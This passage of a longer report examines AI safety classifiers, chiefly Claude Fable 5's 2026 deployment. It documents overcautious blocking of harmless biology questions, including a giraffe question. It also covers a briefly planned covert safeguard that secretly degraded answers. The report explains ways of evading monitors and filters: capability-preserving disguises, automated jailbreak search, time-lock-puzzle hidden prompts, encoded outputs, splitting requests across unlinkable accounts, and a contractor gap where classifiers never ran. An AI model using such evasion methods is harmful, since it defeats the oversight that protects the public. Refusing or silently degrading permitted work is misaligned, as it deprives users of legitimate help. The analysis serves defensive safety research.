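The drop in the model's ability caused by a disguise is only partial protection, because the attacker chooses the disguise. The two attacks differed by almost 17 points, and the researchers expect that people can find others that get through while preserving more of the model's ability. An attacker could measure how much each disguise lowers the model's score on harmless exam questions and keep the one that lowers it least. An expert also needs less help from the model and can spot its errors. The loss may shrink as models improve, since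 a model that decodes a disguise easily has more capacity left for the chemistry.

### When the attacker is a program

Hours of human effort are becoming a less useful measure of robustness, because programs can now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that an automated system at Anthropic found vulnerabilities in safety classifiers within 48 hours. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, adds that the system, called Anvil and built on Claude, found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology settings and tied in the other. In one bounty programme for a biology classifier, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more.

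The difference in queries was even larger in a test of whether Claude's private reasoning could leak. Anvil found its first substantial vulnerability after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. That test involved a different kind of safeguard, so the ratio doesn't apply directly to content classifiers. But the one vulnerability found in 198,000 mostly human-directed queries to the final Constitutional Classifier system would be a poor guide to how many queries a similar program would need.

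Defenders can use the same tools before release and train on whatever they find. An attacker without Anthropic's resources may not have a program as good as Anvil. An operator can also limit how many suspicious requests one account sends, which helps more against a program that needs 100,000 requests than against one that needs 435.

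## Running a classifier after release: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

After release, an operator gets evidence that no test provides, such as complaints from ordinary users and reports from outside researchers. The operator then has to change the classifier while people are relying on it. Anthropic did this repeatedly with Claude Fable 5 between June and October 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that Fable 5 was the first model of its class released to the public. Only the safeguards therefore made Fable 5 safer to release than Mythos 5.

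### A launch with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Suppose harmful requests usually score about 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 would stop them, but one disguised to score 0.5 would get through. A threshold of 0.3 would also stop the disguised request, but it would block every ordinary request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

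Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It later explained that it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate harmless biology questions from dangerous ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology.

An anonymous user test from launch week, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how broad the blocking was. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public set of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43:

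| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |
| Computer security | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| Virology | 11 |
| High-school biology | 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are too small to support the tester's conclusion that the classifier was worse at recognising school biology than virology. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 10% of the time. The classifier was also doing roughly what Anthropic wanted, which was to block nearly all biology, so the four virology questions that got through are arguably more surprising than the blocked giraffe question.

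Anthropic's case for such a broad rule depends partly on the fallback, since a user who still gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses much less than one who gets nothing. But the tester ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from a script with no fallback, and each block returned an error message. When one program runs several copies of the model, such an error can stop the whole job.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The article gives a fallback rate of 100% for one benchmark, ProgramBench, so a score on it would measure Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

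Anthropic could adjust the classifiers without changing Fable 5 itself, so a measured false-positive rate can go out of date within days. Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on June 10 but got a normal answer later the same week.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that was invisible to users. It applied to requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as designing their training systems or specialised chips. The system would make the answer worse, for example by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or changing a small part of its weights, rather than block the request or switch models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated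 in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The plan drew immediate criticism. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Other researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects in part that frontier development has no clear boundary with the rest of AI research, including much safety research, and that Anthropic's classifiers have tended to flag too much. For example, someone studying how small models learn might use the same training code as a company building a large one.

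Secrecy makes these false positives more harmful. When Fable 5 visibly refused to explain protein, a journalist could write about it and Anthropic could fix it. A researcher who got a deliberately weakened answer would probably conclude that the model was bad at the task. She might publish that conclusion, and Anthropic would never receive a complaint. People could also start to suspect the safeguard whenever Fable 5 made an ordinary mistake.

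There is still a reasonable case for hiding a safeguard, because people can probe a visible one. Suppose one of the 16 sentences in a request triggers a block. An attacker who can see the block can find that sentence in four tries by removing half the sentences, checking whether the block disappears, and repeating. If the safeguard secretly weakens the answer instead, he has to judge after each try whether the quality has changed, which takes longer and is easy to get wrong. However, a rival laboratory could give the model tasks with known answers and notice that it scored lower. Secrecy would therefore probably do less to stop well-funded competitors, the people Anthropic seemed most worried about, than to mislead honest users who had no reason to check.

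Anthropic gave up the plan on June 10, one day after launch. Requests in this category would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company told WIRED, in a statement that Willison quotes. He welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The boundary of the category was still unclear, although users could now see when their requests had been flagged.

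### The Amazon report and the July classifier

Two days later, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

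Anthropic investigated and concluded that the bypass was minor and that the researchers had got into the safety margin but not past it. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller one.

This is good evidence that the reported output gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also work on harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to the stronger models, but it had an interest in getting its product back on sale.

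The exploit code also fits less comfortably into the safety margin than the vulnerabilities do. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
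| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing security patches | Allow |

Finding the vulnerabilities belongs in the third row, but writing an exploit belongs in the second, which the classifiers are supposed to block. The finding would probably still get the lowest rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, because scoring stops when a jailbreak adds no capability beyond existing tools. The same finding had kept the model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic justifies the scale by arguing that companies and governments had no agreed way to tell which jailbreaks call for such a response.

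The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier trained to recognise the reported behaviour. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

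The 99% figure applies to "the specific technique" in the Amazon report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against someone who knows about it and varies the approach. The fallback also makes the benefit less clear, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8 declines, the user may get much the same answer. The new classifier makes more sense as protection against use of the technique on harder targets, where Opus 4.8 would be less help.

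The boundary in the second and third rows also moves over time. Finding a particular vulnerability is high-risk while only the best models can do it, and becomes low-risk once other widely available models can too. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A classifier trained on the earlier judgement would keep blocking the request until somebody retrained it.

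It may also be impossible to apply this boundary when the request arrives. When a developer asks Fable 5 to check her code for flaws, neither she nor the classifier can predict what the model will find. An output classifier is more likely to succeed, but it would have to estimate whether other models could have found the same flaw. This may be one reason why the safety margin around vulnerability finding has to be so large.

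To catch new bypasses sooner, Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### The August rewrite of the biology rules

Biology users did not get a better classifier until August 7. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised constitution. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

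People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or help with biology homework, and doctors and nurses could use it for more clinical tasks. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The fallback model was now the newer Opus 5, so users may also have lost less from a false alarm than in June.

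The 85% counts fallbacks, which include correct ones. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks in a given period, and that 100 of them involved content that Anthropic still wants to restrict. The new classifier would cause 150, which could come about in different ways:

| | Restricted content blocked | Harmless content blocked | Total fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
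| New classifier, equally sensitive | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| New classifier, less sensitive | 50 | 100 | 150 |

In the second row, false alarms drop by 94% with no loss of safety, while in the third, the classifier misses half of what the old one caught. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. This suggests the second row is closer to what happened, though a classifier that "generally" triggers may still miss some cases.

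Anthropic could also have cut fallbacks by 85% by raising the classifier's threshold, but that would have let through the flagged questions that scored lowest, whether or not they were dangerous. The rewritten rules gave the classifier new examples of the difference between, say, explaining a blood test and modifying a virus, so Anthropic could move the boundary only where it had a reason to.

Complaints had continued over the summer. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September 1 update could also reduce cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users.

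Anthropic defended its caution by pointing to Fable 5's abilities. The model outperforms experts on some highly complex biology tasks, and the company's assessments found that it could give a malicious user significant help that isn't available elsewhere. Legitimate research can also look dangerous, as when scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine, and people working on weapons know this and can present their requests as ordinary research. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment as evidence that such people exist, including in state programmes.

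The argument for launching early with a broad classifier is fairly strong, because the rewrite took until August. If Anthropic had held the model back until then, biology users would have waited just as long and everyone else would have lost two months. It is harder to judge whether the remaining restrictions do more good than harm. A toxicologist who can't use the model notices at once and can complain, but nobody can count the attacks that a fallback prevented. If complaints are the main evidence an operator gets, it may loosen its rules further than the risk justifies.

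The company verifies professionals' identities through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

### Traffic the classifiers never read

A week after the biology update, Anthropic disclosed the failure mentioned earlier, in which its biology classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. It ended before Fable 5 launched but involved the same kind of protection. About 50,000 people had access to the contractor platforms, so the average was about 2,700 exchanges per person.

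The Next Web reports that a marker Anthropic intended only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for this traffic. The exchanges therefore never reached any review system, and staff could find them later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a less sophisticated attacker. Anthropic wrote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job testing the models.

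Accuracy does not help where a classifier does not run. If misuse is spread evenly over all traffic,

share of misuse caught = share of traffic covered × recall

A classifier with 95% recall that covers 98% of traffic catches 93.1% of misuse if the misuse is spread evenly across traffic. But someone who knows about the uncovered 2% can send all their requests through it, and the classifier will catch none of them, even if its recall on the covered traffic rises from 95% to 99%.

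Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Its later review found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use. Staff read only 92 transcripts, all of them flagged by Claude Sonnet 5, so they could not have noticed anything Sonnet 5 missed, such as a dangerous request split into harmless-looking messages.

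The company also raised its published estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because the February assessment had not considered these platforms. It warned that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. In an earlier case on the same platforms, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that for about two weeks let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this route after an outside tip and closed it the same day.

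In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, the blogger thezvi argues that if somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had literally gone around them, without any jailbreak. He adds that the mistakes that allow this tend to last a long time.

An operator can look for gaps like this one with two simple checks. It can compare the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers scored, and any large difference needs an explanation. It can also send a harmless message that the classifier reliably flags through every product, test platform and internal tool, and see whether the flag arrives. Neither check requires a better classifier, but somebody has to know that the platform exists and include it.

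### Claude's review of its own conversations

Self-assessment is a safeguard in which Claude reviews each conversation after replying. It began running in June, and Zhang and colleagues described it in October. A short added instruction prompts Claude to write a compact report. The user sees neither the instruction nor the report, which states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

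The method needs little computation because Claude has just read the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to read the conversation again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese summary of the work, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers.

Claude learned to write these reports from examples produced by Mythos Preview, a stronger model that had the full safety rules. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward reports with the right format, the right category of harm and a priority close to Mythos Preview's. When the researchers left all examples of financial fraud out of the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud cases, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics. But ability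 matters a great deal, since across four model sizes the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

Fable 5's agreement with a stronger classifier was 78% overall and 94% on high-priority conversations, at a 1% false-positive rate. That rate would be far too high for blocking, because the system would interrupt 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, 20 times as many as a system that refuses 0.05%.

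For review, 1% is manageable because flags can be added up before a person looks at them. According to 凤凰网, the system groups each day's flags by organization overnight and sends accounts with several high-risk flags to the safety team. Suppose that 20,000 customers have 50 conversations each in a day, which makes a million in total, and that the team looks at any customer with at least five flags:

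| | Expected flags | Chance of at least five flags |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with 50 harmless conversations | 0.5 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Customer with 10 harmful conversations and 40 harmless ones | 8.2 | About 99% |

The 10,000 false flags would lead to reviews of only about three innocent customers, while nearly every customer like the one in the second row would be reviewed. The example assumes that false flags are independent, but in practice a toxicology laboratory might collect five every day. A reviewer could recognise the laboratory and move on, and its staff would still have received every answer.

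When the researchers used self-assessment to block replies, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. If those figures describe single attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twice again has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. 凤凰网 explains that blocking shows attackers which wording caused the problem, so they can keep changing it. Silent review gives them no such feedback. Claude also assesses a reply only after finishing it, so a blocking system would have to hold back the whole reply until then.

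Self-assessment is therefore hidden from users, like the safeguard that Anthropic abandoned in June, but it doesn't change the answers they get. An honest user who is falsely flagged loses some privacy if a person reads the conversation, but she isn't misled about what the model can do. Some people will still object, and the headline of the Chinese article describes the system as round-the-clock secret surveillance.

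Self-assessment has found misuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. In one investigation, it identified more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led to a group using Claude Code to automate scams on a large scale. Review can stop an account from continuing, but only after Claude has dealt with the earlier requests, so it is a poor substitute for blocking when one answer could do serious harm, as with biological weapons.

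A disguise that fools Claude may also fool its self-assessment. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate, so O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, expects operators to keep both kinds of check. Claude may also have picked up Mythos Preview's blind spots, since it learned from that model's judgements. The 78% would not reveal this if the stronger classifier had the same blind spots, because the calculation excludes violations that both Claude and the stronger classifier miss.

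## Limits that a better classifier does not remove

Better labels and larger models would prevent many of the errors described so far, but not all. For some policies, no program can always compute the right verdict. For others, a filter may not have enough time to compute it. Sometimes the verdict depends on facts that are not in the text, which is probably the most common problem in practice.

### Predicting what a program will do

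A policy may prohibit language models from writing code that does certain things when run. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can apply such a policy correctly to every program. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

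No filter can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would delete the user's files. Any calculation that leaves the files alone can be turned into a program that performs the calculation and then deletes them. This program deletes the files only if the calculation finishes, so a filter that was always right could be used to determine whether any such calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case.

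*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) generalizes the argument. If a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether the policy prohibits a given text. If no algorithm can, every filter misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a filter that blocks everything prohibited also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

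The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect filter for real models, because they have a maximum output length. The prohibited outputs therefore form a finite list, and a filter could in principle look up each answer, although no general method exists for compiling such lists. Amer and colleagues also show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every prohibited answer and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for the average error rate, and an operator can't use it to predict how often a real classifier will fail.

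An operator can sometimes avoid predicting harm. If the harm is a specific action, such as deleting a file, software that monitors the running program can stop it just before that action. This works perfectly if the software can observe and stop every action. It doesn't help when the harm lies in the text itself, as with instructions that a person will read and follow.

### Answers in code

A second theorem from Glukhov and colleagues applies even when outputs have a maximum length. It concerns a filter that checks only the model's answer. The theorem counts an encoded answer as prohibited if the user can decode it into a prohibited one.

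Suppose the filter permits "The meeting is at noon" and prohibits another sentence. Some reversible code turns the prohibited sentence into the permitted one, and the user may have told the model to apply it. The filter has no information about which codes the user knows, so it can't safely permit the sentence about the meeting. The same argument applies to every other answer, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

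The theorem assumes that the model follows encoding instructions accurately and that the user might know any possible code. The second assumption strongly favors attackers. A user would already need to know a particular dangerous answer to design a code that turns it into a remark about a meeting. A code that works for any answer is more useful, but its output often looks like gibberish, and a filter could block it for that reason alone.

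The proof also doesn't cover a filter that reads the request together with the answer, as an exchange classifier does, because the request may contain the encoding instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not consider filters that read the model's internal activations.

### Filters weaker than the model

A harmful request can be hidden in a prompt that looks ordinary. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers prompt filters that run much faster than the model they guard. It proves that, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model for which harmful prompts can be written so that no such filter can tell them apart from the innocent ones.

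The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to set but take a long, predictable time to solve. A well-known one uses a number n that is the product of two large primes, and asks for the remainder when n divides

r^(2^t)

Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times, one after another, so extra computers don't help. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut, which needs only a few thousand multiplications if t is a billion and n has about 600 digits.

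The hidden prompt then works as follows:

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
3. A small language model writes an innocent prompt, but takes its random choices from this string. For example, where "cat" and "dog" are equally likely as the next word, a 0 gives "cat" and a 1 gives "dog".
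4. The guarded model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The finished prompt has the same statistical patterns as any other text from the small model. A filter would have to solve the puzzle to find the request, and that takes longer than the filter can run.

However, step 4 requires a model built to decode such prompts, and Ball and colleagues accept that this model is contrived. They prove that it can exist, but they don't show that any commercial assistant behaves like it, or how often ordinary disguises get past ordinary filters. A filter on the model's answers might also catch the harmful answer.

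The theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, because that filter can solve the puzzle too. Claude's self-assessment is roughly a filter of this kind. Ball and colleagues object that a filter this capable could replace the untrusted model, and that somebody would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The first objection seems weak when one model both answers requests and filters them, because a user may talk the model into answering a request that it would still recognise as harmful when asked to review it.

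Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter much more powerful than the model can't detect the attacker's prompts. This result requires a model that cooperates with attackers.

Another theorem covers filters that read answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. In the proof, the model hides a puzzle in its choice of words, and the answer counts as harmful if the puzzle's solution is harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these answers from those of a harmless model.

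More computing power doesn't solve the filter's problem in this case, but the result depends heavily on how harm is defined. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. A reader without the key couldn't solve the puzzle either, so the hidden message would be of little use to them. The theorem is more relevant to harm that is hard to foresee than to explicit instructions. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

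### Measuring leaked information

In their third argument, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) said that people can build a prohibited text from permitted answers. In the most extreme case, the filter allows only "yes" and "no". A user could ask whether the first bit of a prohibited text is a 1, then ask the same about each bit that follows. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. This is hardly practical, and a filter on the questions might well stop it. Even so, no label on a single answer can measure how much a person has learned from the whole series.

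Glukhov and a partly different group proposed a measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Let p be the probability that somebody assigns to the correct answer to a prohibited question before they use the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p′ × log₂(p′ / p)

The result is in bits. Multiplying by p′ gives more weight to people who end up confident. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits of leakage, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.03, although both are ninefold increases.

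Suppose that Marta works in one of eight buildings and the policy prohibits telling people which. Somebody asks whether her building is north of the river, whether it has a canteen and whether it has a car park. Each answer rules out half of the remaining buildings:

| Answers received | Probability of the correct building | Total leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
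| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

To someone who starts with no information, each of these three answers alone leaks 0.25 bits. Together they leak 3 bits, rather than the sum of 0.75, and identify the building.

The leakage also depends on what the reader already knows. If a reader has already narrowed the choice to two buildings, the answer about the car park leaks a full bit, four times as much as it would to a reader who knows nothing. The operator can't see how much the answer gives away, because the reader may have ruled out the other buildings using a staff newsletter. A safe limit therefore has to assume the best-informed reader the operator wants to guard against.

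The researchers tested the idea on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They chose questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and used the same classifier to guard a large model's inputs and outputs. A smaller Llama model then tried to find the answers by asking the large model related, less suspicious questions. Average leakage was 0.59 on biology and 0.38 on chemistry, about twice that of a standard jailbreaking method. Each attempt took about six exchanges, and Llama Guard 3 raised 0.03 flags per attempt on biology and 0.11 on chemistry.

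The researchers also describe a defence that limits leakage by withholding answers at random. The system gives the real answer with probability

limit per answer / largest possible leakage per answer

and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. Suppose that the most revealing answer leaks 1 bit and the operator wants to leak at most 1 bit over ten questions. If the answers are independent, the limit is 0.1 bits per answer, so the system answers only one question in ten. Honest people who ask the same questions lose 90% of the benefit.

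A cleverer defence could do better, but the researchers prove that every defence of this type restricts what honest users can learn. An honest user can learn much more than the leakage limit only if their question differs enough from the prohibited one, or if the answer makes people more confident of something the policy allows. A courier with a parcel for Marta needs the same fact a stalker wants, so no leakage limit can let the courier learn it without also letting the stalker learn it.

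The measure is easier to use in a test than in a live filter. A multiple-choice test has a fixed list of answers, but Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can list every harmful intent in advance. A filter's operator would also have to estimate what each user already believes.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures how much an attacker learns from each response about what they are trying to find, such as hidden instructions or a way to jailbreak the model. The number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to this amount. If success requires 10 bits, an attacker who gets 0.01 bits per query needs about 1,000 queries, while one who gets 0.5 bits needs about 20. In the experiments, revealing the model's reasoning or its scores for possible next words added about 0.5 bits per query and cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. Operators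 can therefore slow attacks by showing users less of this information, whether or not the classifier improves.

### Requests that the operator cannot connect

Limiting what ten questions can leak gives little protection if people can open a new account to ask an eleventh. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that reading the requests better can't solve this problem. Suppose that three accounts each ask for a different piece of code. They could belong to a single attacker who combines the pieces, or to three programmers who have never met. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, any rule treats them the same way. Analysing the model's answers or activations doesn't help either, because they would also be identical.

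The researchers built 91 cyberattack programming tasks, each split into about four pieces on average, and collected 11,393 ordinary requests for the same pieces. They first considered an ideal defender that recognises every piece perfectly, and assumed that attackers and ordinary users all use new accounts. To stop every attack, this defender would have to refuse 17.5% of the ordinary requests. If it could refuse only 1% of them, about 94% of attacks would still succeed.

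The defender does much better if ordinary users keep coming back to recognisable accounts. If attackers also give up after one attempt, the defender can stop every attack by blocking requests from new accounts, which refuses only 0.8% of ordinary requests. But with a similar limit on refusals, 37% of attacks succeed when attackers can try twice, and 92% when they can try sixteen times.

Real defences did worse than the ideal one. On task families they hadn't seen, every defence that kept refusals within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

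These results depend on ordinary people often wanting the same code as attackers. When the benchmark contained only one ordinary request for each attack request, one defence reduced attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% with five attempts. The researchers also assumed that attackers can open accounts the service can't link, and public data don't show how often attackers can do this. *Magnet* (2026) found that spreading a task over separate sessions helps attackers with some models but makes no meaningful difference with others.

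The problem is harder when someone uses several providers, because each provider sees only its own part of the traffic. The providers could compare records, but they would have to share information about their customers' conversations.

Attackers already split their work into small tasks that look innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against about thirty targets in which attackers gave Claude Code such tasks. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

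Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this while requests arrive. It scores each conversation for suspicion and groups it with similar ones from other accounts. If a group contains enough suspicious conversations, a language model assesses them together to determine whether they belong to an attack. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate caught 55%.

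This is an improvement, but 1.47% of a million harmless conversations is still 14,700. The monitor's advantage was also larger with only ten harmless conversations per harmful one, and actual traffic probably contains far more than 100 per harmful one. Testers of an early version could split an attack across groups by changing file names and vocabulary. Brown and colleagues improved the grouping in response, but they say the monitor does not solve the problem.

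The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues' monitor works when the parts of an attack resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary work. The other study's benchmark includes many ordinary requests for the same parts, and a version of the monitor tested on it stopped no attacks at any setting the researchers would accept. An operator can't predict which result it would get without knowing how common such requests are in its own traffic.

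### Learning more about the user

A burglar and a householder can send the same question about a patio door, and no classifier can distinguish them from the question alone. Blocking at random doesn't help, because a system that blocks 30% of the burglars also blocks 30% of the householders. Earlier messages sometimes reveal what a person intends, but a careful burglar won't mention planning a break-in.

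Operators can look for evidence outside the conversation. Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, approved users get fewer refusals on cybersecurity requests. When reviewing an application, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks and the intended use. The review probably deters some people, but it still depends partly on applicants' honesty.

Identity checks do more to prevent people from spreading requests across accounts. In the benchmark with 91 tasks, an attacker who needed four pieces and made sixteen attempts at each, using a new account every time, would need 64 accounts. Opening them is easy if signing up takes only an email address, but much harder if each account requires a different person's passport. An attacker with enough accomplices or stolen documents would still get around the check.

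According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data but may have to disclose it in response to a valid legal request. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some users were worried about how the companies would store and use their data. People without a physical ID can't pass the check because Anthropic doesn't accept digital documents.

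Monitoring an account over time creates a different privacy risk, because the operator has to keep a record of what people wrote. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days. An attacker who waits more than 30 days between requests could outlast the shorter period, unless the operator keeps a separate summary. Keeping logs longer would prevent this, but it would also expose more conversations if the logs leaked.

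Many businesses want zero data retention, in which the provider keeps neither their prompts nor the answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required data to be kept for 30 days so that it could detect misuse across several requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted their use of the model as a result, and that Anthropic reversed the policy within three months. Anthropic planned to have customers who wanted zero retention store the data themselves. For Fable 5.2, it still requires safeguards that examine stored usage over a period of time, because some misuse is detectable only across many requests.

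OpenAI wants to detect such patterns without keeping the conversations. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions while remaining compatible with zero data retention. If it works, operators could monitor a customer's requests over time with less loss of privacy, but they still couldn't see what the same person had asked another company.
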